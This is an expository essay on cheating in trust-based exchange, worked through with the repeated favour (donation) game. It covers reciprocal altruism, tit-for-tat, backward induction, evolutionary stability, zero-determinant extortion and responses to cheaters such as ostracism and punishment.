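# Cheating in Exchange Based on Trust, and the Limits of Excluding Cheaters

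## Exchange on trust and the games that model it

In an exchange on trust, one party gives something up before the other has performed, and no outside power can compel the other to perform. Examples are a loan between friends without a contract and a day's work for a neighbour who promises a day in return. Whoever receives first can keep the benefit and give nothing back. Biologists, economists and philosophers have asked why such exchanges happen anyway, and what happens to them as the number of possible partners grows. Much of their reasoning uses the same few simple games.

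Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) retell a simple case that the philosopher David Hume described in the eighteenth century. One farmer's crop needs harvesting today and a neighbour's tomorrow, and each harvest takes two people. If the neighbour helps today, the first farmer will already have the grain in the barn tomorrow and will gain nothing more by helping in return. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home. Both then lose crops that two days of joint work would have saved.

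The problem arises because the farmers' harvests are a day apart. If they could exchange labour simultaneously, each could stop as soon as the other did. In biology, the University of Maryland course notes *Cooperation and Reciprocal Altruism* similarly distinguish reciprocal altruism from mutualism by the delay between receiving a benefit and returning it, and attribute the possibility of cheating to that delay.

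### Trivers's account of reciprocal altruism

Natural selection favours traits that help their bearers reproduce, so biologists need to explain why an animal would reduce its own chances of reproducing to help an unrelated one. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers proposed that such help can spread when the recipient is likely to return it later. He gives the example of a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in. A rescuer has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning, in which case both die. If the two will never meet again, the rescuer is better off staying on the bank. But if the roles later reverse and the rescued man jumps in, each man has faced two one-in-twenty risks, about one in ten in total, instead of a single one-in-two risk.

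The help must benefit the receiver more than it harms the giver, since otherwise the exchange produces no net gain to share over time. The same few individuals must also have many occasions to help each other within a lifetime, and be able to help each other about equally. Long lives provide the occasions, and low dispersal, meaning that animals stay near one another, keeps the same partners together. The animals must also be able to tell each other apart, so that a helper can direct help towards those who have returned it. Stephens, in *Modelling Reciprocal Altruism*, treats this as a real cognitive demand, though not one that only large-brained species meet, and cites an argument by Lee Dugatkin that guppies can do it.

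Under these conditions selection can work against the cheater, who avoids doing one favour but loses later ones in return. Trivers applied the model to fish that clean parasites off other fish, to the warning cries of birds, and to people. He also interpreted human gratitude, guilt, suspicion and moral anger as adaptations that regulate exchange, but this is a conjecture about psychology, and the model does not depend on it. "Altruism" here describes only the single act, which is done at the giver's expense. Many biologists prefer a stricter sense of the word, in which an animal that comes out ahead over its lifetime is not an altruist.

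### The favour game

In the standard model of a favour, the helper loses c and the other player gains b, where b is greater than c. Here, b = 3 and c = 1. Two players choose at the same time whether to help, and the table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other helps | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player helps, refusing earns 3 and helping earns 2. If the other player refuses, refusing earns 0 and helping loses 1. Refusing is therefore better by 1, the amount a helper gives up, whatever the other player does. Two players who both reason this way get nothing, although they could have had 2 each by helping. This makes the favour game a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Stephens adds a second requirement to the usual definition,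 that a pair must not do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. The favour game meets this requirement, since a round of one-sided help yields 3 − 1 = 2 in total and a round of mutual help yields 4.

Researchers usually call it the donation game, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes it as the benchmark for work on how cooperation evolves. The game is a simplification because both players choose at the same time, whereas Hume's farmers act one after the other. This difference matters little once the game repeats.

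The same logic holds for a whole population. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers N individuals of whom i always help and the rest never do, with everyone equally likely to meet everyone else. A helper earns on average b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c, and a refuser earns bi/(N − 1). In a population of 100 with 50 helpers, b = 3 and c = 1, helpers average about 0.48 and refusers about 1.52, so the refusers leave more offspring and their share grows. The average payoff across the population is (b − c)i/N, which falls from 2 when everyone helps to 0 when nobody does, so selection alone drives the population to its lowest average payoff.

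### Meeting again

A repeated game is the same game played round after round by players who can react to earlier rounds. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It can also be the probability of another round, and the expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ). Long lives and low dispersal, which Trivers discusses, both raise δ in this second sense.

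The best-known strategy for a repeated game is tit-for-tat: help in the first round, then do whatever the other player did in the round before. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, as Nowak recounts. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, each favour buys exactly one favour in the next round. The favour costs 1 now. What it buys is worth 3 next round, and therefore 3δ now. Helping pays if 3δ is at least 1, and for any b and c the condition is

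δ ≥ c/b,

which is δ ≥ 1/3 in the example. Nowak states the rule in terms of the probability w of another encounter between the same two individuals, which must exceed c/b for direct reciprocity to evolve.

A threshold of one third is low, corresponding to an expected 1.5 rounds. The threshold is much higher when the cost of a favour, c, is close to its benefit, b. If c is 95 per cent of b, a pair needs δ of at least 0.95, or twenty expected rounds. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* identifies b = c as the point at which the surplus that reciprocity could enforce disappears.

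The same threshold applies if the players take turns, as the farmers would over many harvests. A player whose turn it is to help loses c now and expects to gain b at the next step, and this cycle repeats for as long as the arrangement lasts. A player who stops helping gets 0 from then on. Continuing is worth at least as much as stopping when δb ≥ c, where δ now applies to the interval between one favour and the next.

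### Three tests of a strategy

Helping can pay against a particular partner even if that partner's own behaviour doesn't make sense. One of several tests game theorists use to check both players' behaviour is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by switching while the others keep theirs. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) uses the term in this way. In a single round of the favour game, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual refusal. In the repeated game, two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium at every δ, because nobody gains by helping a partner who will never help.

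A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that no one would want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring that the strategies also form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points that follow a deviation. Tit-for-tat nearly always fails this requirement. Suppose δ is 0.9 and one player refuses once. Under tit-for-tat, the victim refuses in the next round while the offender returns to helping, and the two then swap roles without end. From that round on, the victim's payoffs are 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, with a discounted total of about 11. Overlooking the offence would restore mutual help at once, for a total of 20. A patient victim would therefore rather forgive, and an offender who knows this has no reason to fear retaliation. Below δ = 1/3 the victim would retaliate, but the players would be too impatient to cooperate in the first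 place, so tit-for-tat meets the requirement only when δ is exactly 1/3.

Permanent refusal does better. Both players help until either refuses, and then neither helps again. Once help has ended, refusing is the best reply to a partner who refuses, so both are willing to carry out the threat. Before then, helping for ever is worth 2/(1 − δ), while refusing is worth 3 in that round and 0 afterwards. Helping is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which again gives δ ≥ 1/3. No threat is harsher, because a player who always refuses can never earn less than 0, so if permanent refusal cannot sustain mutual help, no other strategy in this game can.

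Biologists need a test of stability that does not assume players calculate. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody in a population uses it, no rare alternative can invade by natural selection. In a single round, always refusing is stable because a lone helper among refusers earns −1 while the others earn 0. In repeated play, a population of tit-for-tat players can keep out constant refusers if δ exceeds 1/3. It cannot keep out unconditional helpers, who earn exactly as much as the tit-for-tat players around them, so tit-for-tat is not fully stable.

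Constant refusal is also stable in the repeated game, which raises the question of how reciprocity starts. A single tit-for-tat player among refusers loses 1 in the first round of each partnership and gains nothing afterwards. Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), pointed to clustering as one way reciprocity could start. With δ at 0.9, two tit-for-tat players who meet earn 20 each. A small cluster of them outperforms the surrounding refusers, who earn close to 0, if at least one in twenty of each member's partnerships is with another member.

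### Mistakes and known endings

People sometimes fail to return a favour by accident, because they fall ill on harvest day or mean to help and forget. Nowak calls this the Achilles heel of tit-for-tat, because an accidental refusal sets off a long run of retaliation. The two players then take turns at 3 and −1, and each averages 1 per round instead of the 2 they would get from mutual help. The obvious remedy is to forgive some refusals. If a player overlooks a refusal with probability q, the one who refused loses the next favour only with probability 1 − q, and the condition for helping tightens to δ(1 − q) ≥ c/b. At δ = 0.9 in the example, a player can forgive up to about 63 per cent of refusals before refusing becomes profitable. As δ approaches 1, this limit rises towards 1 − c/b, or two thirds, which is the rate Nowak gives for generous tit-for-tat.

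Cooperation suffers more when the players know which round is the last. In that round no future favour is at stake, so both players refuse. Their choices in the next-to-last round then cannot influence the last one, so they refuse there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, accept this result for the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, but note that anecdote and experiment both point to cooperation when the number is finite but large. One explanation, which they develop from earlier work, is that each player allows for a small chance that the other is not a perfect calculator. A player may then find it worth keeping up a reputation for returning favours even when the last round is near. Most of what follows needs only the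 simpler assumption that the players do not know which round will be the last.

### The folk theorem, and what it takes for granted

Mutual help is only one of the outcomes that patience can support. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, covers the rest. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved, it concerns players who see every past action. Take any division of average payoffs that the game makes possible and that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. If the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields that division. (With more than two players the theorem needs a further technical condition, which allows the group to reward those who carry out a punishment.)

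In the favour game the floor is 0, so the theorem covers both the even arrangement, in which each player averages 2, and one in which one player helps every time and the other only every second time, for averages of 0.5 and 2.5. The exploited player accepts 0.5 because the alternative is 0. The theorem therefore shows what patient players could sustain but gives little help in predicting what they will do. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, notes that the theorem also assumes the players have somehow settled on the same equilibrium, which might be harder in a larger group.

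Wolitzky's survey scales payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and calls the extra gain from cheating g. In the favour game, g = c/(b − c), which is 0.5 here. In general, permanent refusal deters cheating when the one-time gain is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later round. On the original scale, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so the condition is 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which again gives a minimum δ of one third.

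That inequality does not include the number of players. In a population that forms new pairs each round, where everyone sees every action and a single refusal ends all help, a cheater gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, whether the population is ten people or ten million. Wolitzky concludes that under perfect monitoring, where every player observes every action, there is no obvious reason why larger groups should find cooperation harder.

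But perfect monitoring is a strong assumption even for a handful of people, and it is hardly believable for a large society. Wolitzky doubts that it holds in any of the survey's cases, which include Kenyan villagers paying for schools and wells, borrowers in the shantytowns of Lima, and traders on eBay. People in a large population may see quite accurately what their current partner does but know almost nothing about how that partner treated anyone else. The cheater in the example loses 2 a round only if the next partner has found out about the cheating.

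## Cheating, and why every trusting strategy can be exploited

A player in the favour game either helps or refuses, so the only way to cheat is to take a favour and return none. Real debts can also be repaid in part. A neighbour who owes a day's harvesting can turn up at noon, work slowly, or send a child instead. Trivers therefore distinguished gross from subtle cheating in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*. A gross cheater returns nothing, or so little that the giver would have done better not to help. A subtle cheater returns something, but less than the giver would have returned in the cheater's place.

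If favours vary in size, we can calculate the boundary between gross and subtle cheating. Suppose one player gives a full favour every round and the other returns a fraction r of one, giving up r to provide a benefit of 3r. The full giver nets 3r − 1 a round and the other nets 3 − r. If r is below 1/3, the full giver loses and the cheating is gross. If r is between 1/3 and 1, both gain and the cheating is subtle. A cheater who returns four fifths of each favour nets 2.2 a round instead of 2, while the victim nets 1.4 instead of 2. A victim with no better partner would still lose that 1.4 a round by walking away. Trivers also thought subtle cheating was hard to detect, because two people may exchange thousands of favours of different kinds over many years and neither can keep exact accounts.

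Trivers expected cheaters to exploit emotions as well. If gratitude is a sign that the receiver will repay, someone who does not intend to repay can gain by appearing grateful, because the giver will expect a return and may help again. Once the victim has noticed the cheating, the cheater can feign guilt to persuade the victim that it is over, then cheat again after the favours resume. Selection would then favour people who can tell sham feelings from real ones. Trivers supposed that everyone has tendencies both to cheat and to be honest, and that the conditions in which a person grows up affect the balance. The account is plausible but hard to test, since it fits sincere and feigned guilt equally well.

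### A definition without intent

Biologists also apply the word "cheat" to bacteria and plants, and some have objected that it implies intention. Ghoul, Griffin and West (2014), in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, kept the word and defined it by effects. They define a cheating trait as one that benefits its bearer and harms a cooperator by diverting the cooperator's help from its proper recipient to the cheat. They classify cheats by whether they could have cooperated, whether they deceive, whether they belong to the victim's species, and whether they always cheat or only sometimes.

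This suggests that, in exchange based on trust, a party cheats when it accepts help offered in expectation of a return, gives back less than the exchange calls for, and gains from the shortfall at the giver's expense. Gain and loss are measured here against full repayment, because a victim of subtle cheating is no worse off than if they had never met the cheater.

If a farmer breaks a leg the night after a neighbour has brought in his harvest, the neighbour is down 1 and the farmer is up 3, just as if the farmer had cheated. But the farmer is not a cheater, because he could not have done the work anyway and so gained nothing by failing to repay. The distinction matters in field biology. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviewed research on cooperation between species and found many low-quality partners but very little fitness data to show that any of them were cheaters. Emily Jones, one of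 the review's lead authors, said in a UC Santa Barbara announcement that to count as cheating, a behaviour must give one partner an advantage and also put the other at a disadvantage.

But inability to repay is not always an excuse. Someone who borrows from one neighbour after another, knowing they can't repay, profits by taking help on false terms. Ghoul and colleagues' classification allows for cheats who could never have cooperated. A giver has reason to stop helping whether or not the partner cheated, at least until the partner can repay.

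An honest mistake is different because it can save the debtor work. A farmer who forgets the date of his neighbour's harvest gains a free day, and the neighbour suffers a loss. A definition that concerns traits does not cover a single lapse. It would apply if the farmer regularly forgot what he owed but never what others owed him, even if each lapse were sincere. His neighbour could discover this only by keeping count over many exchanges, which tit-for-tat cannot do because it responds only to the previous round.

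A partner who repays slightly less each time is harder to classify. Suppose the first return is 5 per cent short of a full favour and each later one is 5 per cent smaller than the one before. A victim who compares each return only with the last will see small changes that could be bad luck. But the fifth return is almost a quarter short of a full favour, and the twenty-second is the first to fall below one third of it, the point at which subtle cheating becomes gross. If the terms were equal favours, the partner has been cheating since the first return. If the victim has come to accept smaller returns, the terms may have changed, and it is no longer clear how much the partner owes.

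### The argument from the time lag

The case for thinking that any exchange on trust is open to cheating rests on four premises:

1. The giver pays c before the receiver performs.
2. No outside power can make the receiver perform.
3. Performing costs the receiver something.
4. The receiver will pay that cost only to avoid a larger loss later.

The receiver therefore keeps the benefit and returns nothing whenever the later loss, discounted by δ, is smaller than what they would give up by performing. A giver who cannot tell in advance whether that loss will be large enough to deter cheating is taking a risk.

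Exchanging in instalments reduces the risk of giving first but does not remove it. If two farmers divide each harvest into ten parts and alternate, a farmer whose partner stops early loses 0.1 instead of 1. But somebody still has to provide the first instalment, and a partner who has received the last one has no further reason to return it. Some favours, such as rescuing a drowning man, also cannot be divided.

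Most people live under some outside power, and a written loan that a court will enforce is not an exchange on trust. But going to court requires proof and costs money, so a neighbour who is owed a day's harvesting will rarely sue for it. The premise therefore holds for many dealings even between people who could go to court.

Sometimes returning a favour costs nothing or even benefits the person who returns it, so there is no temptation to cheat. *The Evolution of Reciprocity* (André, 2010) models players who move over time between situations where reciprocal help brings them a net benefit and situations where it does not. Helping is costly in the short run in both, and a player's partner cannot see which situation the player is in. The partner has a reason to react to a refusal, because a player who refused last time is probably still in a situation where cooperation brings no net benefit.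 The giver still takes a risk, because the recipient's situation can change after the favour.

The premise that only a later loss restrains the receiver is the least secure one for people. Someone who would feel guilty about keeping the benefit may repay even on the last day of an acquaintance. In the favour game, guilt that lowers the payoff by more than 1 makes helping the better choice. But a giver who cannot tell real guilt from fake does not know which partners would feel that much guilt, and the more honest people there are, the more readily strangers will trust the dishonest ones. Conscience therefore weakens the conclusion from "the receiver will cheat" to "some receivers will cheat", and a giver who meets strangers must still allow for them.

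### Working back from a known last round

When both players know which round is the last, mutual help breaks down in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. In a favour game of exactly ten rounds, two players who each plan to help for as long as the other does can expect 20 each. Either could earn 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 by helping for nine rounds and refusing in the tenth. The other can work this out too. If both then plan to refuse in round ten, each expects 18, but either could earn 8 × 2 + 3 = 19 by refusing from round nine.

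A player can gain in the same way at every earlier round. If both players plan to stop helping at round k, each earns 2(k − 1). A player who stops one round sooner earns 2(k − 2) + 3, which is 1 more. After ten such steps, both refuse from the start, and each earns 20 less than if both had helped in every round.

This reasoning, called backward induction, requires each player to expect the other to carry it through all ten steps, and to believe that the other expects the same of them. The players must also be able to count the rounds. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, describe work on finite automata, simple machines that choose a move based on their current internal state. A machine with too few states cannot tell when the last round has arrived, so it cannot refuse only in that round, and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

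If the length of the game is random, no round is certain to be the last and the induction has no starting point. Endings can still cause trouble when only one partner sees them coming. Someone who is about to emigrate, or to move to another group where nobody knows them, has a much lower δ than the partner believes. If it is below 1/3, cheating pays. (A group that can expel a member before the end can sometimes turn the last round to use.)

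### Giving first means risking one loss

Any strategy that can start an exchange can lose c at least once. If both players wait for the other to help first, neither ever helps, so every exchange needs someone to give first. If that person meets a constant refuser, the refuser gets 3 and the giver gets −1. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which refuses in the first round and then copies its partner, avoids this risk because it never gives more favours than it has received, but two players using it earn 0 however long they play.

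This is a weak sense of "exploitable" because it doesn't specify how much the exploiter can take. Tit-for-tat never gives more than one favour beyond what it has received, so a constant refuser can get 3 from it once and nothing afterwards. Over ten rounds with an unconditional helper, the same refuser gets 30 and the helper loses 10.

### Whether cheaters do best overall

Cheaters don't necessarily come out ahead, even though a constant refuser outscores tit-for-tat whenever the two meet. The table shows why, giving the row player's total payoff over ten rounds.

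| | Tit-for-tat | Always helps | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Always helps** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Always refuses** | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose a share p of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always refuse, and people meet at random. Tit-for-tat players average 20p − (1 − p), or 21p − 1, and refusers average 3p. The averages are equal at p = 1/18. When tit-for-tat players are 5 per cent of the population, refusers are slightly ahead, at 0.15 against 0.05. When they are half, they average 9.5 and refusers 1.5. Refusers fall behind when p is above 1/18, even though they never score less than the person they meet and tit-for-tat players never score more, because refusers earn nothing from one another while tit-for-tat players earn 20.

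The result depends on who else is in the population. If 70 per cent help unconditionally and 30 per cent play tit-for-tat, a lone refuser averages 21.9 while everyone else earns 20. As the backward induction showed, a cheater can also beat a tit-for-tat partner by reciprocating for nine rounds and refusing in the tenth, which earns the cheater 21 and the partner 17. Constant refusers therefore do not do best among reciprocators, but cheaters who know when the game will end can.

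Tournament results also depend on which other strategies are competing. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all the environments they tried. They warn that much of the earlier work ranked strategies by their results against a few somewhat arbitrarily chosen opponents.

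### Why no strategy stays safe

Tit-for-tat succeeds against refusers, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that a population of reciprocators need not stay as it is. A pure strategy prescribes a definite move after every possible sequence of earlier moves, without randomising. Their conclusion counted against Axelrod's view that strategies of reciprocal cooperation are evolutionarily stable.

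The difficulty comes from responses that a population never uses. Unconditional helpers can live among tit-for-tat players because nobody refuses to help, so the rule for answering a refusal doesn't affect anyone's payoff. André, following later work by Lorberbaum, uses the term "twin" for a strategy that differs from another only in such an unused rule. Whether tit-for-tat or its twin does better depends entirely on the rare players who refuse.

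Suppose δ is 0.9, so that a partnership lasts ten rounds on average, and the rare players use suspicious tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player who meets one falls into alternating retaliation and earns about 8.9 in total. An unconditional helper keeps helping after the opening refusal, so both players help from the second round on, and the helper earns 17. Unconditional help therefore spreads. If the rare players always refused instead, tit-for-tat would do better, because it would lose only 1 to each of them while an unconditional helper would lose 10. No single response to a refusal is best against both kinds of rare player. André argues that reciprocity makes sense only if a partner's past behaviour helps predict what the partner will do next, and that a rare deviant's past behaviour need not do so.

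Once unconditional helpers make up about 90 per cent of the population, suspicious tit-for-tat does better than the residents and becomes common too. André requires this second step before calling a population open to invasion, because without it the twin takes over but everybody goes on behaving as before. He finds that tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and several other well-known reciprocal strategies all fail this stricter test.

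Unconditional helpers can also spread by chance. In a finite population, the shares of two equally successful strategies change at random, which biologists call drift. At δ = 0.9, a rare constant refuser earns 30 from each unconditional helper and 3 from each tit-for-tat player, while the residents earn 20 from one another. Refusers therefore invade once unconditional helpers exceed 17/27 of the population, or about 63 per cent. This is also the largest share of refusals that a reciprocator can forgive at the same δ, because a refuser earns the same on average whether 63 per cent of partners never retaliate or every partner forgives 63 per cent of refusals.

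García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion: a neutral mutant, which earns the same as the residents, drifts in and gives an advantage to a second mutant that could not have invaded alone. In *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), they proved that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded this way, provided that the chance of another round is high enough. The proof covers strategies of any complexity, so making a strategy more sophisticated does not protect it.

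Constant refusal can also be invaded, though not by a lone helper. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns the same 0 among refusers and can drift in. García and van Veelen's second mutant helps twice whatever happens and then copies its partner. In the favour game at δ = 0.9, this player loses 1.9 to each constant refuser and earns 17 with each suspicious player, so it can invade once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population. Over a long period, the population should move back and forth between cooperation and refusal.

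García and van Veelen tested this with simulated evolution. They represented strategies as automata with no limit on the number of states and let mutation add a state, delete one, or change a move or a transition. In one run they used 512 players, a 0.75 chance of another round, and the favour game's payoffs with 1 added to each. Average payoffs rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation spread and collapsed. They point out that some earlier simulations were too short to show this. Most of David Fogel's 1993 simulations, for example, ran for 200 generations, which was long enough for cooperation to emerge from a population of refusers but not to show whether it would last.

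A population can leave any equilibrium, but García and van Veelen argue that how long it stays in one depends mainly on which mutations arise and how often. A population could therefore, in principle, cooperate most of the time and still be unstable in Boyd and Lorberbaum's sense.

Randomising does not generally protect a strategy either. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) considers memory-one strategies, which set a probability of helping for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If all four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, selection can favour some invader, unless the strategy belongs to a special class called equalizers. By contrast, *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) identifies a deterministic strategy with a three-round memory, CAPRI, that is evolutionarily robust for any population size and any ratio of b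 to c. Robustness is a weaker requirement than evolutionary stability because it rules out mutants that selection favours, but neutral ones can still drift in.

### Mistakes and assortment

Two years later, Boyd himself showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that the result need not hold if players always have some chance of making a mistake. Every sequence of moves then occurs sooner or later, even in a population with only one strategy. How a strategy responds to a refusal therefore affects its payoff, and an otherwise identical strategy that responds differently no longer earns the same. A pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

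Ordinary tit-for-tat fails this condition, but Boyd shows that a modified version meets it. In one such modification, contrite tit-for-tat, a player who refuses by accident accepts one refusal in return and keeps helping, after which both return to mutual help. In the round of retaliation, the victim receives a favour without giving one and earns 3 instead of 2. An unconditional helper would miss that extra 1 every time a partner refused by accident, so unconditional helpers could not enter the population by drift.

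Boyd shows that constant refusal meets the same condition, so mistakes can make refusal stable as well as cooperation. André objects that, besides occasional mistakes, the argument requires any departure from the usual behaviour to be more likely a mistake by an ordinary partner than the behaviour of a partner with a different strategy. That assumption is reasonable for one refusal, but after two or three in a row the partner is probably following another strategy, and the best reply depends on which. The objection seems right for long partnerships in which mistakes are rare.

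Assortment, the tendency of players to meet others of their own type, protects cooperation more directly because it reduces what a cheater can take. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) measures it as r, the probability that a player of a given type meets that type minus the probability that a player of another type does. A rare refuser meets another refuser with probability r and earns nothing from that meeting. At δ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, refusers cannot invade until unconditional helpers exceed about 81 per cent of the population, compared with 63 per cent under random meeting. At r = 1/3, which equals c/b, refusers gain nothing by invading even if everyone helps unconditionally.

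The amount of protection depends on where the assortment comes from. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, it arises because cooperators stay with each other and leave refusers, so refusers looking for a new partner mostly find other refusers. With b = 3 and δ = 0.8, constant refusal still takes over from some starting populations, but from a smaller range than in a comparison case without assortment. The effect is weakest when refusers are rare, since most of the partners they find are then cooperators.

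### Extortion as subtle cheating

Subtle cheating has a precise mathematical counterpart. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after the method of proof. An extortion strategy makes the player's surplus over the payoff from mutual refusal a fixed multiple, χ, of the partner's surplus.

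Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, work this out for the favour game. The simplest extorter never helps after a refusal, and helps after a favour with probability

p = (b + χc)/(c + χb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, p is 5/7. If the partner helps in a fraction y of rounds, the extorter helps in 5y/7 of them. The partner then averages 3 × 5y/7 − y = 8y/7, and the extorter averages 3y − 5y/7 = 16y/7, which is twice as much for every value of y.

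The partner does best by helping every time (y = 1), which yields about 1.14 a round. The extorter then gets about 2.29, more than the 2 each would get from mutual help. This is the subtle cheater from earlier, with r equal to 5/7, except that the extorter returns a full favour five times in seven instead of five sevenths of a favour every time. As χ falls to 1, the strategy becomes tit-for-tat. As χ grows, p approaches 1/3 and the partner's gain approaches zero.

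Equalizers, the exception to the invasion result above, are another kind of zero-determinant strategy. They fix the partner's average payoff, whatever the partner does. A player who helps with probability 2/3 after a favour and 1/3 after a refusal gives any partner an average of 1. Generous tit-for-tat, at its maximum rate of forgiveness, is also an equalizer and gives any partner an average of 2.

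Press and Dyson concluded that a partner who simply adapts to earn more will give in to extortion. They allowed that a partner who understands what the extorter is doing can refuse instead, and compared the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Refusing to help lowers the partner's payoff by 1.14 a round and the extorter's by 2.29. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on whether the extorter can change strategy in response.

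Extortion does poorly in a population that evolves as a whole, because successful extorters become more common and soon meet each other. Two extorters earn zero from each other, since each sometimes fails to return help and neither restarts it after a refusal. Hilbe and colleagues show that extorters and unconditional helpers can coexist in the ratio c(χ − 1) to b + c. In the example, this is one extorter to four helpers, and everyone averages about 1.83, less than the 2 available from mutual help. Other strategies, including tit-for-tat, can invade this mixture.

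The strongest competitor in their simulations was win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that helps only if both players made the same move in the previous round. When the simulations allowed every memory-one strategy, selection stopped favouring extortion in populations above about ten. Extorters did well in smaller populations, where lowering a rival's payoff helps a player almost as much as raising their own. Extorters also played a temporary part in the spread of cooperation. In a population that always refuses to help, they earn the same as everyone else, so they can become more common by chance. Because they return some favours, more cooperative strategies then have a chance to start. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) also finds that extortion fails except in very small populations, and that evolution favours generous strategies, which accept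 the larger share of any loss relative to mutual help.

Extorters would escape their main weakness if they could avoid each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that zero-determinant strategies can be evolutionarily stable if players using them recognise each other and exploit only outsiders. Extorters also avoid each other when the two sides of the exchange belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes inside it. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of such exchanges, the side that evolved more slowly came to extort the other, and with one set of parameters it took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. The faster side kept adapting to its partners and ended up cooperating on their terms.

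Experiments with people have given conflicting results. An early laboratory test appeared to refute Press and Dyson's prediction that partners would give in to extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reported that when people played long games against a computer program, the extorting program scored higher than the generous one. The program could not be persuaded to relent, as a human extorter might have been.

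## Four responses to a cheater, and the evidence from other species

The victim of an extorter can refuse to help, which leaves both players worse off. A victim of cheating can also leave for another partner, join with others to exclude the cheater, or accept a loss to harm the cheater. These responses require different amounts of information, and the losses fall on different people, so a response that works between two neighbours may fail in a city.

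### Refusal, partner switching, ostracism and punishment

Refusal means withholding help from a partner who has cheated, either for one round, as in tit-for-tat, or permanently. The victim needs to know only how the partner treated them. Refusing spares the victim the burden of the next favour, but it also gives up any mutual help the pair could have resumed. The cheater still receives favours from everyone else.

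Partner switching means leaving the cheater for someone else. It requires an alternative partner, and the victim has to search for one and risk being cheated again. How much the cheater loses depends on how quickly they find a replacement. A cheater who finds a new trusting partner at once collects 3 every round, more than the 2 that honest players get. One idle round between victims cuts this to an average of 1.5. The review *Game theory in biology* similarly reports that, in models, partner switching can make cheating more effective because a cheater can exploit one partner after another, unless victims detect cheaters well or switching lowers a player's payoff.

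Ostracism means a whole group stops dealing with the cheater, including members the cheater has always treated fairly, so the cheater loses every partner in the group at once. All the members need to know who the cheater is, and each gives up whatever they would have gained from the cheater's company.

Punishment means accepting a loss to make the cheater worse off, for example by attacking. In the favour game a player saves 1 by refusing, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 makes cheating unprofitable even in a known last round. But a victim who will never meet the cheater again gains nothing by punishing.

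| Response | Who acts | Who pays | Information needed | What the cheater loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | The victim | The victim, if mutual help could have resumed | How this partner behaved last time | One partner's favours |
| **Partner switching** | The victim | The victim, through search and a risky new start | How this partner behaved, and who else is available | One partner, until a replacement turns up |
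| **Ostracism** | The whole group | Every member who would have gained from dealing with the cheater | Everyone must know who cheated | All partners in the group |
| **Punishment** | The victim or a bystander | Whoever punishes | Who cheated, and where to find them | The harm done, on top of any lost favours |

In a group of two, refusal and ostracism are the same. In a larger group, ostracism can protect people whom the cheater rarely meets. Suppose δ is 0.8 and a farmer exchanges favours with one neighbour every season and with another every tenth season. The farmer gains 1 by cheating the second neighbour. If only that neighbour refuses afterwards, the later loss is worth about 0.24 today, so the farmer still comes out ahead. If the first neighbour also stops helping, the farmer loses a further 8, which is more than the 2 he or she could gain by cheating both neighbours in the same season.

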